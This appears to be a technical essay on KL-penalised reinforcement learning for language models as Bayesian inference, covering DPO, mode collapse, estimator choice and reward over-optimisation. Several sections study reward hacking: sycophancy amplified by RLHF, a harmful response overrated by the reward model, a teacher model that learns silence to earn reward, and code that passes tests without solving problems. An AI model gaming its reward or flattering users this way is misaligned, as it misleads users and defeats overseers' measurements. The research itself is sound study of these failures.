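In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that maximising reward alone is the wrong goal for a language model, because the optimal policy would give all its probability to the highest-scoring response, or to several if they tie. This would happen even if exploration were perfect and the reward captured human preferences exactly. They link the problem to the loss of fluency and diversity previously reported in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They concede that a user may want only the best translation, but point out that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is.

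In the posterior-inference view, developers have two separate tasks, choosing a target distribution and approximating it. The target doesn't have to use exponentiated reward. A developer who wants a model never to swear could give responses with swear words zero probability and leave the others in their original proportions. The developer could then sample from this target exactly, without any training, by discarding every response that contains a swear word.

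Korbak and colleagues also point out that maximising reward without a KL penalty produces degenerate text. Generative distributional control, which minimises a divergence from an explicit target but isn't reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to those of KL-penalised training. The researchers conclude that KL-penalised training succeeds because it matches a distribution, rather than because it maximises reward. The comparison is evidence that the penalty matters, but not that trained models reach the posterior.

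During training on human preferences, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the prior. The posteriors follow the same relationship if rewards under the prior are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Weighting the prior by exp(reward/β), where β is the temperature, then raises the average reward by σ²/β and gives a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ · √(2 · KL). A training run that passed through the posteriors for lower and lower temperatures would follow this curve.

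### Learning from preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the posterior formula to train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β · log( π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, but DPO doesn't need it because preference data compare two responses to the same prompt. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and Z(x) cancels from that difference because it is the same for both responses. DPO replaces the reward difference with β times the difference in log-ratios and adjusts the policy to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Zhang calls β times the log-ratio an implicit reward.

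In the choice version of the two doors at β = 1, the posterior's log-ratio is 2.487 for the ending worth 4 and −0.513 for the right door. The log-ratios differ by 3, as do the two returns.

Cancelling Z(x) also loses information, because the data then determine only the odds between responses that people compared. If people compared only the ending worth 4 with the right door, any policy with odds of 2.01 to 1 between them would fit the data perfectly, even if it chose the ending worth 0 almost every time. Zhang proves that losses that estimate the normalising constant from the data have the same problem, since leaving out a single response can make the solution ambiguous.

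### Training towards the posterior

Zhang's method, KL-regularised policy optimisation (KLPO), fits the formula to numerical rewards. It is meant for asynchronous training, in which an older copy of the model, called the sampler, generates responses while training continues on the current model. Importance weights could correct for the difference between the two, but they become extreme over long responses, and limiting them biases the update.

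KLPO makes the sampler the prior in the KL penalty. For each response it computes the error

β · log( π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ) − R(x, y) + β · log Z(x),

where μ is the sampler and Z(x) is calculated under μ. The error is zero for every response exactly when π is the posterior. KLPO minimises the average squared error over the sampler's own responses. The resulting gradient is the usual one for the regularised score without the importance weight.

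The term β · log Z(x) is unknown but is the same for every response to a prompt, so KLPO can replace it with the average, over a group of responses, of the reward minus β times the log-ratio. The loss is then proportional to the variance of this quantity within the group. In the doors example at β = 1, the quantity starts at 4, 1 and 0 for the three trajectories, with a variance of 0.81. At the posterior it equals 1.513 for all three, so the variance is zero.

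A group of one response always has zero variance, so there is nothing to learn from it. Larger groups take a lot of compute when agent episodes are long, so the main version of KLPO works token by token and needs only one response per prompt. As explained earlier, this version tilts each token's probability by the sampler's ordinary Q-value, so in general its target isn't the posterior over responses.

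The prior in KLPO also changes, because newer checkpoints keep replacing the sampler. A batch that mixes responses from several samplers has several targets, and Zhang shows that even a network of unlimited capacity would have to compromise between them. The paper gives proofs for the method but no experiments, and leaves large-scale testing to future work. Li's squared-error method did better than a policy-gradient baseline on Countdown puzzles, which is some experimental support for losses of this kind.

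### Sampling from the posterior without training the model

A developer who can use a model only through a paid interface can't change its weights. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (AMC) instead applies sequential Monte Carlo to the model's trajectories, without needing its token probabilities. The developer first runs the agent on practice tasks and trains a smaller language model to predict future reward. On a new task, AMC runs 15 trajectories in parallel. At chosen steps, it weights them by their rewards so far and predicted future rewards, then resamples.

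The smaller model learns ordinary values, which are easier to estimate than soft values. The paper found that this worked well compared with the soft-value target, which takes more compute. But ordinary values change the weights. If two unfinished trajectories have success chances of 10% and 50%, then at β = 0.1 soft values weight the second five times as heavily as the first, while ordinary values weight it 55 times as heavily. Resampling can therefore drop more trajectories than the posterior requires.

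The tests covered a simulated online shop (WebShop), text-based science experiments (SciWorld) and Minecraft-style crafting tasks (TextCraft). Each score is for the highest-reward trajectory, averaged over three runs of the experiment. "Best of 15" means running the agent 15 times without resampling.

| Task and model | One trajectory | Best of 15 | AMC with 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
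| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

In most rows, more than half of the improvement comes from having 15 attempts. AMC improves on best of 15 in every row except TextCraft with GPT-5.1, where it does worse. The paper suggests that GPT-5.1 solves these tasks so reliably that its trajectories gave the value model little variety to learn from, so AMC dropped some good attempts. The gain on TextCraft with Llama depended on training the value model. When the same kind of model estimated values from a prompt alone, the score was 0.296, no better than best of 15.

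The paper also compares AMC with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method that samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. With the same 3-billion-parameter model, AMC overtook GRPO on SciWorld when AMC used 25 trajectories. The AMC experiments ran on two desktop graphics cards, while GRPO training needed eight data-centre processors.

These scores don't measure the posterior's expected return, because picking the best of 15 trajectories adds another selection step. In the two-door example, a single run of the prior earns 0.7 on average, while the best of 15 runs earns 2.61, and the chance that at least one of the 15 earns a reward of 4 is 54%. For AMC, the paper also reports the average of the five best trajectories in each set of 15, and AMC improved this average on every task.

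### When tools give random results

A web search or a software test can return different results for the same request. The posterior then changes the odds of those results too, as it does in the two-doors example when the ending is left to chance.

In Zhang's minimal example, the agent has only one possible action, after which a fair coin flip determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. The only possible policy has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so the best regularised score is 0.5. But at β = 1, β · log Z is 0.62, and the posterior probability of a reward of 1 is 73%.

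*Agentic Monte Carlo* treats the environment's responses as part of the prior, so its target has this distortion. Whether that causes harm depends on how the developer uses the trajectories. The best of 15 runs earns 2.61 in the chance version too, because the agent keeps a result it has already obtained. Choosing the best run requires an environment that the developer can copy or reset, such as a simulated shop. An agent with only one live attempt can't choose among outcomes, and it would earn 0.580 by following the posterior's action probabilities.

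With right-or-wrong rewards, the posterior policy earns at least as much reward as the prior, as shown earlier, though it may not be the best policy. The risk is greater when rewards take many values, such as when an agent gets partial credit for a task.

### How concentrated the posterior is

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual settings make the posterior itself put nearly all its probability on a single response. The argument builds on the rule, explained earlier, that a reward difference of Δ multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(Δ/β).

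A commonly used value of β is reportedly 0.001. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. If the reward model scores two good essays at 0.8 and 0.9, the posterior practically never produces the one scored 0.8.

This limits what Korbak and colleagues can claim for the penalty. Any positive β prevents the posterior from putting all its probability on one response, but a very small β leaves the others with negligible probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a theorem that KL penalties prevent collapse because every response the prior allows keeps a positive probability, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ would satisfy it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected-return objective, which the penalty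 counteracts but does not change, so developers have to tune β carefully.

The second argument is that if two correct answers receive equal rewards, their posterior odds equal their prior odds at every β. A rare correct answer therefore stays rare relative to a common correct one.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. Across several penalty weights and random seeds, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. Because the rewards were equal, the exact posterior would have kept the base model's odds between the two numbers. Unless those odds were already extreme, training caused some of the collapse.

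Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA) changes the reward to spread probability evenly among good responses. It uses the good response with the highest prior probability as an anchor. Every other good response gets a new reward, equal to the anchor's reward plus β times the log of the ratio of the anchor's prior probability to that response's. All good responses then have the same posterior probability. If both winning endings count as good in the choice version at β = 1, the 4 and the right door each get probability 0.429. The new rewards don't reflect differences in quality above the threshold, so the expected return is 2.14 instead of 2.705.

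On open-ended chat prompts with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, MARA with the usual penalty scored 1.451 on a reward model it hadn't trained against, compared with 1.317 for GRPO and 1.166 for the base model. It gave 4.14 functionally distinct answers on average, against 3.96 for GRPO, but its answers were slightly less diverse in meaning by one measure (0.186 against 0.193).

### When training misses the posterior

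Researchers often measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that pass@1 often rises while pass@k falls when models are trained on rewards that a program can check. If the reward is correctness, the exact posterior can't have a lower pass@k than the prior for any k, because it is at least as likely to answer each problem correctly. If pass@k falls by more than chance would explain, the trained model isn't the posterior on those problems.

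For example, suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. If training raises the first to 100% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 26% to 50%, but average pass@100 falls from 93% to 50%. The posterior would raise the success rate on both problems.

*The Choice of Divergence* attributes the pattern partly to the direction of the KL divergence. The reverse KL, which the regularised score uses, is reputed to make a policy concentrate on one group of good answers and miss the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when the policy is too simple to match its target. A policy flexible enough to match the target will do so if it fully minimises the KL divergence in either direction, so any lack of diversity must then come from the target or from incomplete training.

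The dynamics of training are another possible cause. Suppose a policy has a separate parameter for every complete response and training follows the exact gradient of J. The log-odds between two correct responses then change at a rate of

( π(y₁) − π(y₂) ) · ( 1 − J ).

The more common response pulls further ahead until the model is always correct. A small KL penalty would eventually restore the prior's odds, but so slowly that a run may stop long before then. This calculation only illustrates the effect, because neural networks share parameters between responses.

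### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Software can't sum over every possible response to calculate the KL divergence, so it uses sampled tokens. Let ρ be the prior's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. The two most common estimates are

K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

Both have the correct average when the samples come from the current policy. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, so many developers prefer it.

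An estimate of the KL divergence can have the correct average but the wrong gradient, because changing the policy also changes which tokens it samples. Some programs subtract the estimate from the reward, which accounts only for the change in sampling. Others add it to the loss and differentiate it, which ignores that change. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the gradients in *A Comedy of Estimators* and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

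| Estimate and position | Average gradient of the penalty | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, highest scores |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of the forward KL at each token | Stable, lower scores |

K1 in the loss adds noise to the gradient but has no effect on average, because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1 and the average gradient of their logarithms is therefore zero.

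With K3 in the reward, the extra ρ term subtracts the gradient of the forward KL. For a single decision, the effective penalty is KL(π ‖ π₀) − KL(π₀ ‖ π). For the policy that goes right nine times in ten, this is 0.368 − 0.511 = −0.143, so the penalty is now a bonus for moving away from the prior. The bonus grows without limit as the policy's probability of an action that the prior takes approaches zero, which is consistent with the collapse in the experiments.

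K3 in the loss is the form that popular versions of GRPO use. For a single decision, it penalises the forward KL, whose optimum GX-Chen and colleagues derive as

π(y) = β · π₀(y) / ( Λ − R(y) ),

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three trajectories in the choice version at β = 1, the probabilities are 0.726 for the 4, 0.111 for the 0 and 0.163 for the right door. The posterior's are 0.601, 0.099 and 0.299. This optimum still earns at least as much as the prior, because the forward KL is also never negative and is zero for the prior. The improvement guarantee can therefore survive when the Bayesian equivalence doesn't. For longer responses, however, the gradient ignores how early tokens affect the penalties at later ones, so the one-line proof no longer covers it.

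In Shah and colleagues' experiments, putting K1 in the reward did better than putting K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which it was not trained on. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. The averages cover three random seeds, with 32 attempts per question.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which uses the divergence of later tokens to evaluate earlier ones, also got better results with K1 than K3 on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The sum of later K3 values can never be negative, so it can't separate helpful departures from harmful ones. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of training on data from older policies, where each form of the penalty needs its own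 weighting to give the right gradient.

### Training without a penalty

Some training recipes leave out the KL penalty. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that fine-tuning then no longer minimises a divergence from the tilted prior, so the equivalence doesn't cover every result with checkable rewards. If the reward is 1 or 0, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, however it divides its probability among the correct answers, so the final policy depends on the path training takes. According to the lecture, learning from the model's own samples still tends to reach solutions with a small KL divergence.

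When a model trains on up-to-date samples, a weaker penalty can improve scores. Shah and colleagues found that smaller values of β gave higher performance on mathematics problems with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model asynchronously on Countdown, with sampler lag settings of 5, 10 and 20. Those runs became unstable without a penalty, but either of the two stable forms of the penalty prevented this at β = 0.005. None of the penalties has an exactly correct gradient in that setting, so the penalty helped by stabilising the optimisation.

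### Does training only reweight what the base model can do?

The subtitles of two 2025 papers conflict on how reinforcement learning affects language models' reasoning. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* is subtitled "How Reinforcement Learning Constrains Language Models", while *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues, is subtitled "Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models".

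The posterior formula doesn't settle the dispute. It defines the posterior as a reweighting of the prior, but this rules out very little, because a language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every string of tokens some probability. A suitable reward could therefore produce a posterior with almost any behaviour.

In practice, training is usually limited by how often the model samples a correct answer. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. At β = 0.05, the exact posterior would solve it 99.8% of the time. But with five responses per prompt, as in the experiments of Shah and colleagues, the problem would have to come up about 200,000 times on average before the model produced one correct answer. Until then, the rewards for that problem give no information about how to solve it.

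Falling pass@k scores support the view that training narrows what a model can do, but they describe particular training runs, not a limit of the method. Similarly, if a trained model solves a problem that the base model failed 1,000 times, this does not prove that training added a new ability. The base model's true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so training may only have made a rare solution common.

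Training on easier problems can also raise a model's success rate on a harder problem it has never solved, because the training changes the network's parameters. The equivalence can't predict how far this learning carries over, because the posterior for each prompt depends only on the prior's responses to that prompt and their rewards.

### Resetting the reference model

*ProRL* combines long training with periodic resets that replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Each reset sets the penalty back to zero and changes the prior, which would otherwise stay fixed. If training reached the regularised optimum before every reset, the resets would have the same effect as lowering the temperature, as explained earlier.

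At the very small penalties that GX-Chen and colleagues describe, an exact optimum would already be close to the highest reward, so resetting the reference model would add almost nothing. If resets still help in such runs, it is probably because training hasn't reached the optimum and the old reference model is limiting its progress. Shah and colleagues note earlier findings that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with a penalty and training without one. Zhang and colleagues' method also updates the reference model repeatedly.

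When the reference model is reset during training, the improvement guarantee compares each new policy only with the latest reference model. The penalty also no longer limits the total distance from the original model, so it gives less protection to abilities the reward doesn't measure.

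## Does more measured reward mean more of what was wanted?

More measured reward can come with less of what people wanted, because the improvement guarantee covers only the measured reward, R. R is often a substitute for the quantity people want, U. For example, R might be a reward model's prediction of human preferences. Lowering the temperature β never lowers the average R under the posterior, but the average U can rise for a while and then drop below its starting value.

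### The covariance rule

The log of a response's posterior probability is log π₀(y) + R(y)/β − log Z. As 1/β increases, the second term changes at the rate R(y), and log Z changes at the rate E[R], the average reward under the current posterior. The probability of a response therefore changes at the rate π\*(y) · (R(y) − E[R]). Multiplying by U(y) and adding up over all responses gives

**rate of change of E[U] = E[U · R] − E[U] · E[R] = Cov(U, R).**

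The covariance is positive when responses with above-average R tend to have above-average U. If U is R itself, the covariance is the variance of R, which is never negative, so the measured reward can't fall. (The rule describes the posterior, so it covers the regularised optimum only where the two coincide.)

Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt. A bland response has R = 0 and U = 0, a good one has R = 1 and U = 1, and a harmful one that the reward model overrates has R = 4 and U = −4.

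| 1/β | Bland | Good | Harmful | Measured reward | Wanted value | KL from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the prior) | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.503 | 0.495 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.262 | 0.710 | 0.029 | 0.824 | 0.596 | 0.176 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.514 | 0.416 | 2.178 | −1.149 | 2.386 |

The covariance of R and U is 0.234 under the prior and −0.238 at 1/β = 1. The wanted value peaks at 0.619 when 1/β is about 0.78, so at 1/β = 1 it is already falling, though still above its value under the prior. It drops below that value when 1/β is about 1.23. Samples from the prior would give little warning of this decline, because R and U have a correlation of 0.88 under the prior.

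### Sycophancy as an example

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the covariance rule to explain why preference training can make models agree with users' false beliefs. It also shows that the total change in U is exactly the covariance between U and exp(R/β) under the prior, divided by Z. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives the same identity for steering a model with a substitute reward.

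Tilting multiplies the odds of a yes/no trait, such as agreement, by the average of exp(R/β) among responses with the trait divided by the average among responses without it. When the temperature β is high, agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. At low temperatures, a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common even if their group's average reward is lower.

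Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several responses made the model more sycophantic as the number of candidates grew, while on the rest it made the model less sycophantic.

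Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that keeps the agreement rate from rising, which subtracts β times the log of the ratio from the reward of every agreeing response. In the three-response example at β = 1, this lowers the harmful response's reward by 3.38 and raises the wanted value from 0.596 to 0.726. They did not test the correction in training. It needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained against a detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

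### What a limit on the KL divergence guarantees

A small KL divergence limits the possible harm even if R is badly wrong. The identity for the regularised score holds for any reward, so we can use −U as the reward. No policy π can then score above the best score, which at any temperature θ gives

E₀[U] − E_π[U] ≤ θ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + θ · log E₀[ exp( (E₀[U] − U)/θ ) ],

where E₀ is the average under the prior. If U always lies within an interval of width B, the last term is at most B²/(8θ), a standard result known as Hoeffding's lemma. Choosing the θ that makes the right-hand side smallest leaves

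**loss in U ≤ B · √(KL/2).**

When U is 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise, this is Pinsker's inequality: the event's probability can't change by more than √(KL/2).

The bound needs no assumption about R or the training method, but it is weak. In the last row of the table, B is 5 and the KL divergence is 2.386, so the bound allows a loss of 5.46, more than the range of U. The actual loss is 1.644. To guarantee a loss of at most 1% of the range, a developer would have to keep the divergence below 0.0002 nats.

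Rare events have a tighter limit. Sorting responses into harmful and harmless can't increase the KL divergence, so if the harmful ones have probability p under the prior and q under the new policy,

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀).

If an event has a probability of 0.1% under the prior and the policy's divergence from the prior is 0.1 nats, the event's probability under the policy is at most about 3.7%. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser bound of 22%. At 10 nats, an event that the prior produces once in a million responses could have a probability of 76% under the policy.

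### Heavy-tailed errors

The bound also requires U to have a limited range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when rewards are unbounded and heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the prior as small as we like. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

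The proof uses a policy that makes extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the prior. A new policy raises the chance of a reward above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000 and otherwise behaves like the prior. This adds about 15 to the average reward, while the policy's divergence from the prior is only 0.0003 nats. If the extreme rewards are errors and U is light-tailed, the average U hardly changes. Applying the same construction to −U shows that a tiny divergence can allow unlimited expected harm if the harms are heavy-tailed.

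Heavy tails also make Z infinite at every β, so there is no posterior and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence than to find these low-divergence policies. A bounded reward prevents this problem.

When R is U plus an independent, light-tailed error, tilting keeps U and the error independent. Cov(U, R) then equals the variance of U, so the average U can only rise, provided Z stays finite. If the error depends on U, this guarantee can fail even when the error averages zero at every value of U. In one example, mediocre responses have noisy rewards and the rest have exact ones. Selecting for very high rewards then selects mediocre responses with large positive errors, and the average U returns to its starting value.

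Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts with two open reward models. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from the prior by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer and more extreme errors.

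### Measured over-optimisation

The rise and fall in the example also occurs in experiments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores stood for U. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised language models against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

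d · (a − b · d) for choosing the best of n responses, and d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more preference data gave higher gold scores.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher measured reward but not a higher gold score. They warned that this might depend on their training settings. By contrast, Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence, though training may take longer.

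*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that direct preference optimisation and related methods also over-optimise. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, the over-optimisation formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results about twice as closely as a quadratic curve did.

How far a developer can safely go depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

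gain in true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K follows from the argument for bounded U, with σ²/(2θ) in place of B²/(8θ). The limit from M arises because M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

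They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also computed the exponential tilt directly on 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, so errors in policy training could not affect the results. The highest gold score grew roughly in proportion to √(log M). For the smallest reward model, a formula with log M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to √M or M fitted much worse.

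### A prior that only imitates trusted people

A KL penalty is meant to keep a model close to behaviour that people trust, but the prior is usually a model trained to predict human text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to such an imitation without staying close to the people it imitates. If the people never take some action but the imitation gives it a small probability, a policy that matches the imitation exactly has an infinite KL divergence from the people.

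The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event and reward-seeking behaviour afterwards. Past data fit both equally well. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the imitator gives the switching hypotheses at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. A policy that makes the switch therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits, however long it runs afterwards. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

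To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in a student's replies. The base model, Mixtral, served as both the prior and the student. With a total KL budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which the base model itself predicted more silence. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's conversations better than the trained model's 89% of the time. With a budget of 10 nats, the figure was 85%.

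The experiment supports one part of the argument, that a small divergence can be enough for a lasting switch to simple behaviour. It doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, and real networks are not ideal Bayesian imitators. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a prior that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. With the remaining probability, the system asks a person for help. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a policy that stays close to this prior is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the behaviour of the trusted people. Nobody yet knows how to compute this prior efficiently.

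### The case for the penalty, and alternatives

Cohen and colleagues still prefer the KL divergence to total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give the same event. Under a total-variation limit, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise the measured reward, even if the prior is perfectly trustworthy. If the KL divergence from the prior is finite, the policy at least gives zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the prior.

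Divergence may also predict damage that the reward doesn't measure. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the divergence on a new task predicted how much a model forgot of its old tasks (R² = 0.96). They measured the divergence from the prior to the new policy, which is the opposite direction to the usual penalty.

But the penalty doesn't distinguish mistaken high rewards from correct ones. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that raising the temperature slows the movement of probability towards harmful responses but can't ensure that it stops. Ensuring that requires a signal correlated with the harm. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and proposes correcting the reward instead.

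How a policy is trained to reach a given measured reward may also affect its true reward. In experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resetting the reference model gave a similar measured reward to lowering β, as the theory predicts, but a significantly higher true reward. The posterior formula can't explain that difference, so the paper looks for an explanation in the training dynamics.

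Checking responses with a program avoids the errors of a learned reward model. If the check is exactly right, R and U are the same. If a pass/fail check is imperfect, expected U on any one prompt still moves in only one direction as β falls, because tilting shifts probability from failing to passing responses without changing the mix within either group. If expected U rose and then fell on one prompt, training would have departed from the posterior.

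The mix of correct and incorrect solutions that pass the tests can itself be bad. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem once in 1,000 attempts and passes the tests without solving it once in 100. At β = 0.1, the posterior passes the tests 99.6% of the time but solves the problem only 9% of the time. No value of β can raise the solve rate above one in eleven, though stricter tests or a better prior could.

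## In what sense is the result Bayesian?

The trajectory posterior is a belief about which trajectory the prior policy produced, given only that O occurred. The calculation treats the rewards and transition probabilities as known, so the posterior isn't a belief about the environment. It also isn't a belief about which trajectory is best. In the choice version of the two-door example, the ending worth 4 is certainly the best, but its posterior probability at β = 1 is only 0.601.

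Since nobody observes O, no data determine how strongly it should count as evidence. The developer decides this by choosing β. Halving β raises the probability of the 4 from 0.601 to 0.973, although the developer has learned nothing new about the doors.

### A loss in place of a likelihood

Statisticians use the same formula under the names generalised Bayes and Gibbs posterior. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, consider someone who wants to estimate a quantity such as a median but has no full model of the data. They replace the likelihood with a loss l(θ, x), which measures how badly a candidate value θ fits an observation x:

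posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · exp( −w · l(θ, x) ).

With trajectories as the candidates, −R as the loss and 1/β as the weight w, this is the tilted prior.

Their main requirement is coherence, meaning that updating on two observations in turn must give the same result as updating on both at once. They prove that, within a broad family of divergences, only the KL divergence meets this requirement. Repeated policy updates have a matching property, since n rounds at temperature β give the same policy as one round at β/n. But a statistician makes a new observation before each update, while the policy loop uses the same reward every time. Repeating the update is a legitimate way to optimise, although as inference it would count the same evidence n times.

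In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the likelihood fixes the weight at 1. For other losses, Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to set it, such as matching the posterior's intervals to conventional confidence intervals. Another method equates the average loss expected from the data with the average loss expected from the prior. For squared-error loss, a normal prior and data with variance σ², this second method gives w = 1/(2σ²), the same weight that a normal likelihood implies. These methods rely on data that vary from sample to sample. A known reward function has no such variation, so a developer can't use them to choose β.

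Bissiri and colleagues regard the result as a valid update of beliefs. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, agree only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the data. They call the result a belief posterior in that case and a decision posterior otherwise. A decision posterior is a randomised decision rule that is optimal for someone who wants both a low loss and to stay close to a default.

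The trajectory posterior passes their test only because O is an invented event. For each trajectory, a likelihood must sum to 1 over all possible observations. This holds if the probability of O is exp((R − c)/β), where c is the largest possible return, and the remaining probability is assigned to O not occurring. Bayes' rule therefore holds exactly within the invented model, but without that model the result is a decision posterior.

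This affects how to interpret Z. In the choice version at β = 1, the prior probability of O is 8.3% with c = 4 and 3.1% with c = 5, but the posterior is the same. Adding constants to two reward functions can therefore change which one has the larger Z. Z can still be used to compare two priors under the same reward and β, because the constant cancels.

McAlinn and Takanashi also explain why the optimal policy is random. Under the standard axioms of expected utility, a random choice is worth the average of its options, so always taking the best option is at least as good. Preferring a particular random policy requires something extra, such as a penalty for leaving the default. They justify the KL penalty by requiring that the best rule for two unrelated problems treat them independently. Among a broad class of divergences, only KL guarantees this. The argument doesn't apply when decisions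 interact, for example through a shared budget.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) applies the generalised view to language models, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as a "pseudo-likelihood". It uses the same template for in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. These examples are real observations and the task is unknown, so the ideal answer is based on a belief posterior. The reward-based version has the same algebra, but the model has no unknown fact to infer.

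### Conditioning on a real event

If O were a real event, its likelihood would determine the reward up to an additive constant, so the developer could not choose the reward freely. For example, suppose O is the event that a human grader accepts the response. If the grader would accept one response with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3, the two responses' rewards at β = 1 must differ by ln 3, or about 1.10.

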